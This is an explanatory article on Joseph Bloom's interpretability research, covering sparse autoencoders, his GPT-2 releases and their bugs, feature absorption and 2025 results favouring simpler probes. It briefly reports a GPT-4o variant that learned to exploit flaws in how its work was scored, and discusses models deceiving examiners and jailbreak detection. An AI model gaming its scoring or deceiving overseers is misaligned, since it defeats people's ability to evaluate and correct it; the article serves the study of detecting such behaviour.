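# Joseph Bloom on whether interpretability and sparse autoencoders can deliver AI safety

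## Joseph Bloom and the case for studying a model's internals

Joseph Bloom is an AI safety researcher who heads the Model Transparency team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. He works on interpretability, which is research that explains a neural network's behaviour by studying what happens inside it. Training a language model adjusts a huge number of numerical settings until the model predicts text well, but its developers cannot tell from reading those settings why it gives one answer rather than another. This matters for safety because a model could behave well in tests for reasons that will not hold later. Researchers disagree about whether interpretability can expose such a model and whether their time would be better spent on other methods. Bloom has argued for interpretability since 2023, and has also co-written work on the faults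 of its best-known tool, the sparse autoencoder.

Bloom came to AI from biology. He studied computational biology and statistics at the University of Melbourne and worked in a laboratory that used machine learning to design proteins. After another degree, in business analytics, he spent two years at a start-up in proteomics, the large-scale study of proteins. In *Joseph Bloom on choosing AI alignment over bio*, a September 2023 interview with a sibling, he traces his career change to mid-2022, when he read Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay on "dying with dignity", a very pessimistic account of humanity's chances against advanced AI. Bloom took the essay as a challenge and spent two to three months comparing AI with engineered pandemics, the risk that best fitted his training. He concluded that biological disasters severe enough to cause extinction were improbable, though lesser ones were more likely.

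From early 2023 he did independent research on decision transformers, networks that choose actions by continuing a sequence of past observations, actions and rewards. A $25,000 grant in July 2023 paid for six months of this, according to *Regranting in 2026*, an account of small grants in AI safety. He also helped maintain TransformerLens, an open-source package for examining language models, and led the careers programme at ARENA, a course that trains engineers for AI safety. He then joined MATS, a mentoring programme, where he worked under Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, and turned to sparse autoencoders. He wrote SAELens, a library for training sparse autoencoders, and co-founded Decode Research, which builds interpretability tools, before he joined AISI.

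### Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Each list is a point in a space with one dimension per number. Much interpretability work assumes that features, the concepts a model represents, correspond to directions in this space. On this assumption, the further the point lies along the direction for "this text is French", the more strongly the model represents the text as French.

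Researchers who already know which concept they want can look for its direction with a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the activations. The probe learns the weights from labelled examples, such as sentences marked true or false. Probes take little compute to train, but each one detects only the property its labels describe.

Finding concepts that nobody has thought to label is harder, partly because of superposition. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions if their directions overlap. For example, a two-dimensional space can hold three feature directions, $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$, each of length one and 120 degrees apart. No two of them are at right angles, so a feature along $d_1$ also registers, negatively, along $d_2$ and $d_3$. This does little harm as long as the features rarely occur together, but if all three occur at equal strength,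 they cancel out and the information is lost.

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) presented the sparse autoencoder (SAE) as a way to untangle such overlaps without labels, and with far less computing power than the original model's training took. An SAE is a small second network. It receives an activation vector $x$ from the model, turns it into a longer list $f$ of units called latents, and tries to rebuild $x$ from them while keeping most latents at zero. In a common version, which *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) traces to work by Bricken and colleagues in 2023, the equations are:

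$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}(x - b_{dec}) + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\, f + b_{dec}$$

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The vector $b_{dec}$ is a learned baseline, which the SAE subtracts at the start and adds back at the end. Each row of $W_{enc}$ is a pattern for one latent, and multiplying the activation by that row measures how well the two match. The entries of $b_{enc}$ set how strong the match must be for each latent to activate, because ReLU replaces negative results with zero. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is the direction that one latent adds to the rebuilt vector $\hat{x}$, in proportion to how active the latent is.

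Training minimizes the loss $L$. The squared error penalizes bad reconstructions, the sum of the latents penalizes activity, and $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy the SAE gives up to reduce that activity. (Designers usually fix the length of the columns of $W_{dec}$, since otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the latents and stretching the columns.) The idea is older than language models. *Position* (2025), a position paper on the uses of SAEs, takes this kind of penalty from work by Coates and Ng in 2011.

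The three directions in the plane show why the penalty is there. Suppose the activation is $3d_1$, meaning that one feature is present with strength 3. The latents (3, 0, 0) and (4, 1, 1) both reconstruct it exactly, because the three directions sum to zero. Both have zero squared error, but the penalty is lower for (3, 0, 0), which has a single active latent and sums to 3 rather than 6. The encoder can also produce (3, 0, 0). If its rows are the three directions and its biases are zero, the dot products with the activation are 3, −1.5 and −1.5, and ReLU sets the negative ones to zero.

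The penalty is based on a guess that a model uses few of its concepts at any one moment. The loss doesn't measure whether the latents make sense, so that has to be checked afterwards. As *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes, researchers look at the inputs that activate a latent most, or they push the model's activations along the latent's decoder direction and see what changes. The 2023 paper on language models expressed the hope that this approach might one day lead to "enumerative safety", in which a complete list of a model's features would guarantee the absence of dangerous behaviour such as deception.

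### The dispute of August 2023

Charbel-Raphaël (2023) had already criticized that hope in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, published on 17 August 2023. He went through Neel Nanda's list of some twenty ways interpretability might reduce the risks of AI and rejected most of them. He admitted overstating his claims so that readers would argue with them.

His general complaint was that another method works better than interpretability for nearly any safety purpose. He thought that if Google DeepMind announced it had caught a model deceiving people, its researchers would far more likely have used ordinary prompting than interpretability alone. Interpretability also hadn't predicted much. Researchers had noticed sudden gains in ability by measuring behaviour during training, and had looked inside the network for an explanation later.

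He was most confident in his case against enumerative safety. A feature that responds to guns may belong to a dangerous model, or to one that is just good at recognising guns. The properties people fear, such as skill at hacking or a model's awareness of its own situation, are abilities of the whole system that draw on many harmless parts, and a system may deceive even if no single part is deceptive. Researchers also had no agreed definition of a feature. As for reverse engineering a model in full, the published examples were tiny. One well-known analysis explained how GPT-2 small, an early language model, gives one name a higher probability than another when it predicts a single word. Another, on a network with two layers, took four rounds of refinement to account for 86% of the loss.

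Charbel-Raphaël also worried that interpretability was drawing people away from other safety work. By his count, 14 of the 16 final projects at ARENA in June 2023 were on interpretability. The organiser of that round replied that the projects were meant to teach engineering and group work, not to produce safety research. Charbel-Raphaël did not want interpretability to stop, but he wanted more people working on governance, on tests for dangerous capabilities, and on keeping models' written reasoning readable.

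People who replied to the post had very different standards of proof. The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that breakthroughs open up uses nobody could have listed beforehand, citing electricity and Galileo's astronomy. Charbel-Raphaël answered that this "proves too much", since it would excuse any line of research from scrutiny. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind saw the work as a bet on new "affordances", meaning new things that safety researchers would be able to do. For instance, if a tool could reliably report which topics a model was internally considering, two AI systems in a debate could criticise each other's hidden reasoning as well as their stated arguments. Ryan Greenblatt was closer to the post's view. He thought that mechanistic interpretability, the bottom-up study of neurons and circuits, would have to succeed very ambitiously to be useful at all. The bar he proposed was explanations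 good enough to build a model that performs as if it had received 90% of the original's training compute. He wrote that existing explanations fell far below that, even on hand-picked examples.

Bloom's comment under *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* begins "Strong disagree". He wrote for himself, as one of the junior researchers the post was meant to redirect, and said that he had not worked through the whole article in detail. He sided with Ngo and Shah. He considered mechanistic interpretability close to a natural science, and expected it to progress over time and support other approaches to alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend).

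His main example came from medicine, where biologists have learned to redirect the immune system against cancer while understanding the body only in part. Bloom thought that people take such results for granted once they exist, and are then too sceptical of young fields. The equivalent in AI would be to find where a model represents its goal and replace that goal with a better one, an idea called "retargeting the search". This was his strongest motive for working on interpretability and one of the few ideas that the post had called promising. He cited steering vectors, directions that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour, as a recent technique of this kind, and expected further progress in understanding to produce more.

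Bloom conceded part of the gun-detector argument. He agreed that it makes little sense to call a feature dangerous by itself, and he was "pretty partial" to the view that the phenomena relevant to alignment will lie beyond the theories that interpretability researchers were then developing. Those phenomena might resemble a nervous system, while the field was still working out the biochemistry. But he added that biochemistry is hugely relevant to neuroscience, whereas transistors reveal little about the software that runs on them. Charbel-Raphaël replied that engineers study transistors to make computers faster, and make software safer by other means, such as automatic testing, standards and legal liability.

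Medicine shows that people can intervene in a system they only half understand, but it is a weaker guide to deception. Doctors can run a trial and count the survivors, whereas a model that successfully deceives its examiners gets the same score as an honest one. Bloom put the difference well in the September interview, when he explained that pathogens worried him less than AI because smallpox "didn't fight back". His comment also didn't address whether the time would be better spent on other work. Charbel-Raphaël was asking what another hour of interpretability achieves compared with an hour of something else. The likelihood that a young science will eventually produce useful results cannot settle that, especially for people who expect dangerous AI soon.

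Part of the argument has since shifted in Bloom's favour. In a later review, posted as a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël conceded that some of his claims were now incorrect and that interpretability looked more feasible, mainly because of SAEs, though he stood by his priorities. Another commenter said Charbel-Raphaël's claim that the field was nowhere near detecting deception was true when written but false by 2025, citing an OpenAI study of a version of GPT-4o that had learned to exploit flaws in how its work was scored. This version and the ordinary model both showed 0% misalignment on the main behavioural test, but an SAE latent associated with a "toxic persona" was noticeably more active in the altered one. Studying the internals therefore revealed a difference that the main test missed, although the researchers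 knew beforehand which model they had altered.

### Learning which concepts a model uses

Around the start of 2024, Bloom explained his aims to his funders more fully in a progress report on the grant platform Manifund. He divided the work into two problems. Algorithm identification means working out the steps a network takes to get from its input to its output. Ontology identification means working out "how a neural network thinks about the world", in practice by matching variables inside the model to things in its environment. He called ontology identification a prerequisite for reasoning well about goals and agency in neural networks.

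A goal concerns some state of the world. Suppose a network steers a figure through a maze and always ends at a green square in the top corner. It may be seeking green squares or top corners, and its behaviour won't show which unless somebody moves the square. To find out from the network's internals, a researcher has to know whether it represents colour, position or both, and which of these representations drives its choice of moves. Without that knowledge, a claim about the network's "goal" is just another description of its behaviour.

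Bloom's experiments had already shown him some of the difficulty. With Jay Bailey, he had found and altered internal representations in a model that acts in a simple grid world, after several attempts to trace circuits had failed. With Matthew Watkins, he studied spelling in the language model GPT-J. The model receives text in chunks rather than as individual letters, but the researchers knew how the words were spelled and could check whether the model had inferred it. They found directions that encoded which letters a chunk contained. But when they deleted a letter from the representation, the model tended to answer with a later letter of the same word. Bloom concluded that predicting the effects of manipulating a concept may be a significant problem, separate from identifying it. This complicates the August argument that understanding would bring control. He also told his funders that he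 could not claim this work had advanced alignment or interpretability much.

By then his enthusiasm had moved to SAEs, which he compared to DNA sequencing in cell biology. If biologists sequence an organism's DNA, print a copy and stitch it back in, the organism should survive. Similarly, a model should keep working when researchers replace its activations with an SAE's reconstruction, but Bloom reported that in practice its performance suffered. He also worried that the sparsity penalty leads an SAE to find few active latents whether or not the model's own concepts are arranged that way. The SAE could therefore return a tidy list of concepts that are not quite the ones the model uses.

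Bloom knew that these were close to the doubts critics were raising. In a January 2024 comment on the LessWrong post *Does your paradigm beget new, good, paradigms?*, he wrote that people sceptical of his area were often surprised to find him "very much in agreement with them about a number of issues". He disagreed with their proposal to shift focus to something else, and preferred to work out how the present approach might have to change into another one. He suggested that researchers ask whether the value of their work depends on their being right about many things, or comes largely from discovering where they are wrong.

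Research programmes do often improve this way, but somebody who counts every failure as a discovery will never find a reason to abandon one. A check from outside the field would help, and Orgad, Barez and colleagues propose one in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*. They describe "mounting concern" that much interpretability work has had no practical effect, and argue that the field should judge its findings by whether they enable concrete decisions and interventions beyond interpretability research.

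## The GPT-2 autoencoders and the case for open tools

In February 2024, Bloom released twelve SAEs for GPT-2 Small, one for each layer, in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (Bloom, 2024). Other researchers tried them on their own machines, which gave his work an outside check. GPT-2 Small was weak by the standards of 2024, but interpretability researchers had already studied it at length.

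Each SAE takes as input the residual stream, a list of 768 numbers that the model keeps for every token (a word or piece of a word). Each layer reads this list and adds its own results to it, so the SAE's input is the sum of everything the earlier layers have added. Bloom gave each SAE 24,576 latents, 32 for each of the 768 numbers, and trained it on 300 million tokens of web text. He published the trained weights, his code, the training curves and thousands of dashboards. Each dashboard shows the passages that most activate a latent and the words that the latent makes more likely to come next. For instance, one latent in layer 2 makes the first names of presidents more likely.

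Training the SAEs was cheap. In the progress report to his funders, Bloom estimated 12 hours of computing per SAE at $3 an hour, or about $400 for a set of twelve. He called this a lower bound because it left out trial runs and later analysis. By the release, he had cut training to about three hours per SAE, or about $108 for the set at the same rate.

Much of the saving came from practical advice, which he passed on in the post. Some latents die during training and stop activating altogether. ReLU then holds their output at zero, so they get no signal that could revive them. Others are dense, activating on more than one token in a hundred, which helps reconstruction but usually leaves them without a clear meaning. A lower sparsity penalty keeps more latents alive but also makes more of them dense. Bloom used Anthropic's ghost gradients technique, which adds a term to the loss that pushes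 dead latents towards the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

Within a day somebody found a mistake in his version. The method should compute $e^{z}$ from a dead latent's input $z$, but Bloom's code computed $e^{\mathrm{ReLU}(z)}$. For a dead latent, $z$ is negative, so ReLU made it zero, the result was always 1, and the encoder learned nothing from it. Bloom then ran the comparisons he had skipped. The SAEs were still good, but the later layers had few dead latents mainly because he had also halved the size of the SAEs, which hid the bug. He put the correction at the top of the post.

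### Putting the reconstruction back

The test implied by Bloom's DNA comparison is to put an SAE's reconstruction back into the model at one layer and measure how much worse the model's predictions become. The usual measure is cross-entropy loss, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better, and GPT-2 Small on its own scores about 3.3. Bloom's post gives these figures for some of the layers:

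| Layer | Variance explained | Average active latents | Loss with the SAE in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.2% | 12 | 3.32 |
| 3 | 97.0% | 26 | 3.48 |
| 6 | 93.9% | 50 | 3.44 |
| 9 | 92.1% | 71 | 3.45 |
| 11 | 93.3% | 59 | 3.57 |

At layer 11, the typical probability of the correct token falls by about a quarter. Reconstruction error is a poor guide to how much an SAE harms the model's predictions. The layer 3 SAE captures more of the variance in the activations than the layer 9 SAE, but harms predictions slightly more.

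Bloom called these scores "pretty good", but a reader disagreed. On the Pile, a standard collection of text, a rise of 0.3 in loss is roughly the gap between Pythia 2.8B and Pythia 410M, two models from the same family that differ almost sevenfold in size. Each of Bloom's figures also came from inserting a single SAE, and the errors might add up with all twelve in place. Another commenter thought the comparison with Pythia was probably about right, though the two losses were measured on different texts, split into tokens in different ways.

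Bloom agreed to soften the claim to "pretty good as compared to our previous results". He hadn't tried several SAEs at once, but he had seen errors in early layers spread to later ones, and it bothered him "quite a bit" that SAEs didn't preserve performance better. He also thought that DNA might explain the problem. One or two wrong base pairs in a printed gene can kill a bacterium, so a fairly accurate measurement can still do a lot of damage when somebody puts it back. (Many such changes in real DNA are harmless, so this is an illustration rather than evidence.)

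If he is right, a bad score is hard to interpret, because it could come from small errors in a list of the right concepts or from a list of the wrong ones. Bloom suggested borrowing another practice from sequencing, where laboratories run the same method many times. Researchers could train many SAEs on one model and see whether they find the same features. Agreement would rule out random error but not a bias that all the SAEs share, such as one from the sparsity penalty.

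People in the thread also disagreed about how much the loss matters. One argued that detecting lies or explaining a single narrow task doesn't require an SAE that preserves everything the model can do. The opposing view was that success on narrow data proves little. For example, one direction can perfectly reconstruct the activations on a single token without explaining anything, and explanations of that kind would fail on new prompts. The problem would be worst for behaviour like deception, which may depend on general mechanisms that a model uses across many subjects. Someone replied that large models might not have such mechanisms and might instead rely on a huge number of "dumb heuristics", but admitted that neither side could prove its case.

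### The 128-token limit

A more serious flaw in the release emerged when Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher with his own SAE code, tried to reproduce Bloom's figures for layers 1 and 7. His sparsity matched Bloom's, but his losses were far higher. Marks thought he and Bloom were equally likely to have a bug. He wondered whether Bloom was counting padding, the easily predicted filler tokens that bring short texts up to a fixed length. He also noticed that Bloom's formula for variance left out a step.

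Bloom recomputed his losses over more text and got similar values. He accepted the correction to the variance, which changed little, and thought there was an 80% chance that some simple bug explained Marks's results. Marks then confirmed that they were both using the same activations and switched to the web text Bloom had trained on, but the gap remained. Marks measured a loss of 6.45 at layer 1, where Bloom had reported 3.33, and 4.38 at layer 7, where Bloom had reported 3.45.

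Next, Bloom loaded one of Marks's SAEs into his own code. The SAE performed badly, and Bloom concluded that his code and Marks's treated the baseline vector $b_{dec}$ differently. Marks pointed to the lines in his code that showed they treated it the same way. When Bloom tried the rest of Marks's SAEs, his explanation fitted only some of them, and he withdrew it as "way too hasty".

Logan Riggs, another SAE researcher, found the cause. Riggs loaded Bloom's SAEs, got results close to Bloom's, and noticed that performance dropped markedly after the first 128 tokens of a text. Bloom had trained and tested on passages of 128 tokens, roughly a hundred words, while Marks had tested on passages of any length. When Marks cut his texts to 128 tokens, he reproduced Bloom's numbers.

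The likely explanation is how GPT-2 encodes word order. It adds a separately learned vector for each position in a text, and an SAE trained on only the first 128 positions has had no training on the vectors for later ones. Marks had also trained his own SAEs on texts of at most 128 tokens, but they didn't fail on longer texts. They were for a Pythia model, which encodes position differently, and he had varied the length of the training texts.

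For safety work this is worse than a 0.3 rise in loss. Auditors would want to examine conversations and documents much longer than a hundred words, and Marks warned that on ordinary inputs "things will go off the rails pretty quickly". Nobody could have found the problem from Bloom's table alone. Marks and Riggs needed the weights to run the SAEs and the code to rule out other explanations, and their different choices about test data also helped. Publication didn't fix the SAEs, though. Bloom said he would train on longer passages in future, but the updates at the top of his post cover only the ghost-gradient bug. Users can learn about the limit from the comments, or from pages such as Neuronpedia's *0-RES-JB*, which gives the context size of the first SAE as 128.

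### SAELens and Neuronpedia

Bloom warned readers of the release that his codebase was "pretty crazy right now". It grew into SAELens, a library that researchers can use to train an SAE or download a published one in a few lines of code, according to its documentation, Decode Research's *SAELens*. The documentation also says the library works with any model built in PyTorch, a common software framework for neural networks, and lists Bloom, Curt Tigges, Anthony Duong and David Chanin as authors. Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) report in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* that the library is now in its sixth major version and that Chanin leads its development.

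Neuronpedia is a website where people can look inside models without running any code. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created it in 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small, and for a time it was a game in which players explained neurons. In early 2024 it dropped the game to serve researchers instead, a decision Lin (2025) credits to Bloom's direction in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*. Bloom's SAEs were among the first it hosted. Visitors could browse the dashboards, enter their own text to see which latents responded, and read explanations written by a language model. Testing new text is an important check because the passages that activate a latent most can be misleading about what it does the rest of the time.

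When Google DeepMind (2024) released Gemma Scope, a collection of hundreds of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, Neuronpedia provided the public demonstration. Bloom, Tigges and Lin, working as Decode Research, planned 40 million dashboards for Gemma Scope, compared with a total of about 295,000 latents in the twelve GPT-2 SAEs.

Neuronpedia is still growing in late 2026, and SAEs are now only part of it. Bloom's first set remains available, and Chanin has added SAEs for recent models such as Gemma 4. Neuronpedia's *Introduction* also lists tools that trace the steps inside a model as it writes, browse its attention heads, or translate its activations into plain English. The site still covers individual neurons, which it began with, and now has 8.6 million of them. AI has made such tools cheap to build. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) write in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse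 Transformers* that building one often takes "a few dollars and a well-crafted prompt". The results are hard to find and badly organised, so they started a public catalogue. A shared platform may now be more useful for keeping results in one place than for saving researchers from writing software.

### A genome project for neural networks

Bloom valued results that other people could inspect. He told his funders that his GPT-2 SAEs had the best public documentation because he had shared the loss curves, code and dashboards. When someone else sought funding on the same platform for an optimistic essay about alignment, Bloom replied that he would like to see more results like those the essay discussed, but doubted that paying people to promote them was a good use of money.

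Bloom also expected the work to become too large for individual researchers. In a comment on the difficulty of training SAEs for larger models, he pointed out that biologists had set up the Human Genome Project because sequencing the human genome was too expensive and ambitious for anyone to do alone. He thought interpretability might need something similar, though he added that "collaborating is hard".

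This has proved only partly right. Large collections of SAEs now exist, but single organisations such as Google DeepMind and Alibaba trained them, and what people share is mostly the hosting and software. The comparison with the genome also has a weakness. People's genomes are nearly identical, and one reference sequence has served medicine for decades, but Bloom told one questioner that SAEs are "model specific", so studying Pythia requires SAEs trained on Pythia. A collection of SAEs therefore loses much of its value when developers replace the model, as Google has done twice since Gemma 2.

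The Q&A in Neuronpedia's March 2024 launch post includes the question "what if SAEs suck?" The team answered that its work would then help researchers find this out quickly, for instance by comparing SAEs with other techniques. The site has since hosted SAEBench, a set of tests for SAEs, and material from AxBench, a Stanford project in which simple baselines steered language models better than SAEs did. A reader of the launch post asked how anyone would notice if SAEs were picking up patterns in the text rather than in the network. Bloom cited an experiment in which Anthropic trained SAEs on a model with random weights and got noticeably different features. But training also pushes a model to learn the patterns in its text, and he admitted he didn't know what observation would distinguish the two cases.

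### The streetlight objection

Good tools also affect which problems people choose. One commenter on LessWrong argued that newcomers to AI safety should be warned about research within the current paradigm. It is more tractable and better funded than theory, and gives quicker feedback, but it is "inevitably streetlighting", like looking for lost keys under a lamp because the light is better there. *The Field of AI Alignment* later made this argument more fully. It attributes the pattern to selection that favours people who do easy things, though it allows that those might be the right things to do.

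Bloom answered "Half-agree". He thought interpretability researchers could choose problems closer to the hard part of alignment, or at least problems that many approaches to alignment will have to solve, such as ontology identification. But he conceded that many people now working in these accessible areas didn't understand the alignment problem well enough to see where the streetlight effect might be misleading them. He had expressed similar doubts in the discussion of the optimistic essay, where he wrote that he didn't think the field was short of "ambitious, optimistic people".

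The release of the GPT-2 SAEs supports the objection to some extent. Bloom's post included a list of starter projects, and a student could begin one in an afternoon. The tools made this work easier while leaving the theoretical problems as hard as before, so they probably drew in some people who would otherwise have tried something else. They also let those people catch mistakes in the SAEs, as Marks and Riggs did, but the objection is about whether anyone should be studying SAEs at all.

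The commenter wasn't satisfied with Bloom's example either, because empirical work on ontology identification looks for things people already recognise. A sufficiently advanced AI may think with concepts no human has. Bloom partly answered this in another discussion, about a model trained on the board game Othello, where he wrote that "you don't get to pick the ontology". An SAE learns without labels, so it can find directions nobody thought to look for. But someone still has to work out what an unfamiliar direction means, and a dashboard helps only if a person can see what its passages have in common.

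## What sparse autoencoders miss, and the negative results of 2025

The board game Othello let researchers check whether SAEs find concepts that a model is known to represent. OthelloGPT is a small language model that learned to predict legal moves from transcripts of games. Linear probes can read from its activations whether each of the 64 squares is empty, holds a piece of the player about to move, or holds an opponent's piece. In a March 2024 LessWrong post, a researcher compared such probes with an SAE. The probes could accurately read 180 combinations of square and contents. The SAE had 1,024 latents, but individual latents accurately tracked only nine of those combinations, all of them for empty squares.

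"Accurately" here means with an AUROC above 0.9. AUROC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The researcher's copy of OthelloGPT had a 5% error rate in predicting legal moves, compared with 0.01% for the original. But a group at MATS had trained SAEs on the original and found much the same thing. Training on earlier layers and changing the SAE's design, partly in response to a criticism from Bloom, later raised the count from nine to 33.

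Bloom made his remark about not getting to pick the ontology in reply to this post. He argued that a successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but that the model may not use it in that form. For example, the model might track groups of squares, and a probe could still recover the contents of one square from them. Bloom expected latents for whether a square was a legal move, but he saw no strong reason to expect latents for what each square contained, since nobody knew how OthelloGPT chose its moves.

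He also thought that the sparsity penalty would favour latents that represent combinations of facts. If the model represents two facts about the board, A and B, an SAE might learn one latent for "A and B" and another for "A without B", because then only one of them is active at a time. Only the two latents together would track A. Bloom therefore predicted that small groups of latents would classify the board well, and suggested training probes on them to test this.

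Later work supports his reasoning more clearly than it supports his prediction. Another researcher in the discussion found that latents in OthelloGPT's later layers often represented several neighbouring squares at once. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) reports that SAEs captured such composite features more robustly than linear probes did. Neither result shows how accurately a square's state can be predicted from a few latents.

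Bloom called the post's boldest claim "overclaiming", and the post's author reworded it but made a good point in reply. An advanced AI might contain some concepts that people would recognise and others that they wouldn't, and an SAE might return only the unfamiliar ones. Bloom's argument explains why this needn't mean the SAE has failed to describe the model, but the argument is less help to an auditor who needs to know about one particular property.

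### Feature absorption

Six months later, Bloom was the last author on *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024), which described a closely related fault called feature absorption. In feature absorption, a general latent fails to activate on some inputs because a more specific latent represents the feature instead. The paper appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2025.

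The researchers chose a task with known answers, naming the first letter of a word. They prompted the language model Gemma 2 2B with text such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and recorded its activations on each word. They then trained a probe for each letter and looked for the matching latent in Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope SAEs, but no SAE did as well as the probes.

One latent in layer 3 seemed to mean "starts with S". Its F1 score, which combines how many S words it catches with how often it is right, was 0.81 out of 1. It was active on most S words but not on "short", where a latent for variants of that word was active instead. Setting the "short" latent to zero reduced the model's preference for the answer S far more than zeroing any other latent did. This effect disappeared when the researchers removed only the part of the latent's direction that lay along the S probe, so the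 "short" latent had also been supplying the spelling information.

Bloom's own example is a "starts with E" latent that is silent on "Europe". To see why training rewards this, let $e$ be the direction for "starts with E" and $v$ the direction for "Europe", both of length one and at right angles. On the word "Europe", the activation is $e + v$. An SAE with a separate latent for each direction needs both at strength 1, so the sparsity penalty counts 1 + 1 = 2. A single merged latent can do the same work:

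$$e + v = \sqrt{2} \cdot \frac{e + v}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The fraction has length one, so the merged latent needs a strength of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. Both versions reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the merged one has the lower penalty. The "starts with E" latent must now stay off for "Europe", because otherwise the SAE would add $e$ twice. Changing the latent's encoder row from $e$ to $e - v$ can keep it off. The row's dot product with $e$ alone is still 1, so the latent still activates on other E words, but its dot product with $e + v$ is 0.

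The paper's proof doesn't fix the length of the merged direction, so the penalty can fall further, from 2 to 1. The researchers also trained a small SAE on four artificial features. It recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared once one feature occurred only alongside another. In a version where the general feature varied slightly in strength, the two latents had typical activations of 1.27 and 0.22, for a total of 1.49, still well below 2.

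Absorption can therefore occur even if a model's features really are directions and only a few are active at once. It only requires some concepts to imply others, as "pig" implies "mammal". Changing an SAE's size or sparsity didn't solve the problem, and larger, sparser SAEs tended to show more absorption. The researchers found it in every language-model SAE they tested, including their own SAEs for Qwen and Llama models. They thought their measure probably underestimated absorption, since it counted only cases where the general latent didn't activate at all and one other latent clearly took its place.

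A latent for deception could similarly respond to most lies but fail to respond to one kind, and a dashboard of its strongest examples wouldn't show the gap. The researchers could find the gap at "short" because they knew how the word was spelled, but nobody has comparable ground truth for a model's hidden intentions.

In a later comment, Bloom pointed out that absorption also clutters circuits, the diagrams researchers draw of how parts of a model work together on a task. A spelling circuit should need one latent for "starts with E". With absorption, it also needs the latent for "Europe" and every other latent that has taken over some E words. The diagram then has many more parts, although the model may be doing something simple.

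### Comparisons with simpler methods

Absorption became one of eight tests in *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), which compared more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. Bloom was one of five authors who contributed equally, and he helped build the software. The tests covered reconstruction, how well a language model could explain the latents, and how cleanly the SAEs separated concepts. One practical test was whether SAEs could be used to remove dangerous biological knowledge from a model without damaging its other knowledge.

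Designers had mostly tried to improve reconstruction at a given level of sparsity, but SAEBench showed that this didn't reliably improve the other scores. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn concepts at several levels of generality at once, were slightly worse at reconstruction, but at the usual levels of sparsity they were the best design on five of the eight tests, including absorption. For the other designs, increasing the number of latents from about 4,000 to 65,000 generally improved reconstruction but made absorption worse.

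SAEBench mainly ranks SAEs against one another. Its team noted that simpler methods beat SAEs on several of the benchmark's tasks, so a high rank doesn't show that an SAE is the best tool for a job.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this directly on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline came from a front page. For each task, they trained five standard kinds of classifier on a model's raw activations. The SAE classifiers used only the 16 or 128 latents whose activations differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples. They expected SAEs to help most under difficult conditions, for instance with few examples or many wrong labels.

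To imitate someone choosing a tool for real work, they picked the best method on one set of examples and scored it on another. With plenty of balanced data, this procedure picked an SAE for 14 of the 113 tasks, but including SAEs among the options slightly lowered the average score. SAEs also did not help on average when examples were scarce or one answer was much more common than the other. When labels were wrong or test examples differed from the training ones, ordinary logistic regression did better.

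A latent's description can be misleading. For example, a latent described as detecting "mentions of living rooms" identified the English phrase almost perfectly, with a score of 0.99. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, its score fell to 0.64 because it didn't activate on the French phrase at all.

How often SAEs won depended heavily on the strength of the competing method. Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAEs on one dataset, using information from a whole text rather than just its last token. When Kantamneni's team also used whole texts, the share of datasets on which SAEs won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. The team then trained a competing probe that could use the whole text too, and the share fell to 8.7%. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team called its results "substantially more negative" than those it had posted a few months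 before.

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported similar results on a task closer to safety, detecting whether a user wants help with something harmful. They trained classifiers on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from different datasets, including unfamiliar jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to get around a model's refusals. A linear probe scored about 0.999. The best single SAE latent did worse, even after the team retrained the SAEs on chat conversations.

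Using five or more latents closed most of the gap, which fits Bloom's idea that a concept may be spread over several latents. But on unfamiliar prompts, these classifiers lost more accuracy than the linear probe did. The team had expected the opposite, thinking that a classifier using a few meaningful concepts would be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training data.

The team responded by giving fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority. It also cited other groups' failures in removing knowledge and steering models, but said that SAEs could still be useful in some situations. The team had itself built Gemma Scope, and one of its leaders was Neel Nanda, Bloom's former mentor. By December, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) was describing a broader move away from trying to understand models completely, towards work that researchers could test on safety-related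 tasks.

### Replies to the results

Sam Marks, who had tried to reproduce Bloom's GPT-2 results in 2024, disagreed with DeepMind's interpretation. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce a classifier that works better on new data, so the experiment was weak evidence about whether SAEs break activations down correctly. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that such a large gap still suggested the SAEs had missed the right concept, unless the model had no single concept of harmful intent. The team also admitted it was now less sure that an ideal SAE should perform better. The cause of the failure remains open, but it is fairly clear that anyone with good labelled examples of harmful requests should start with a probe.

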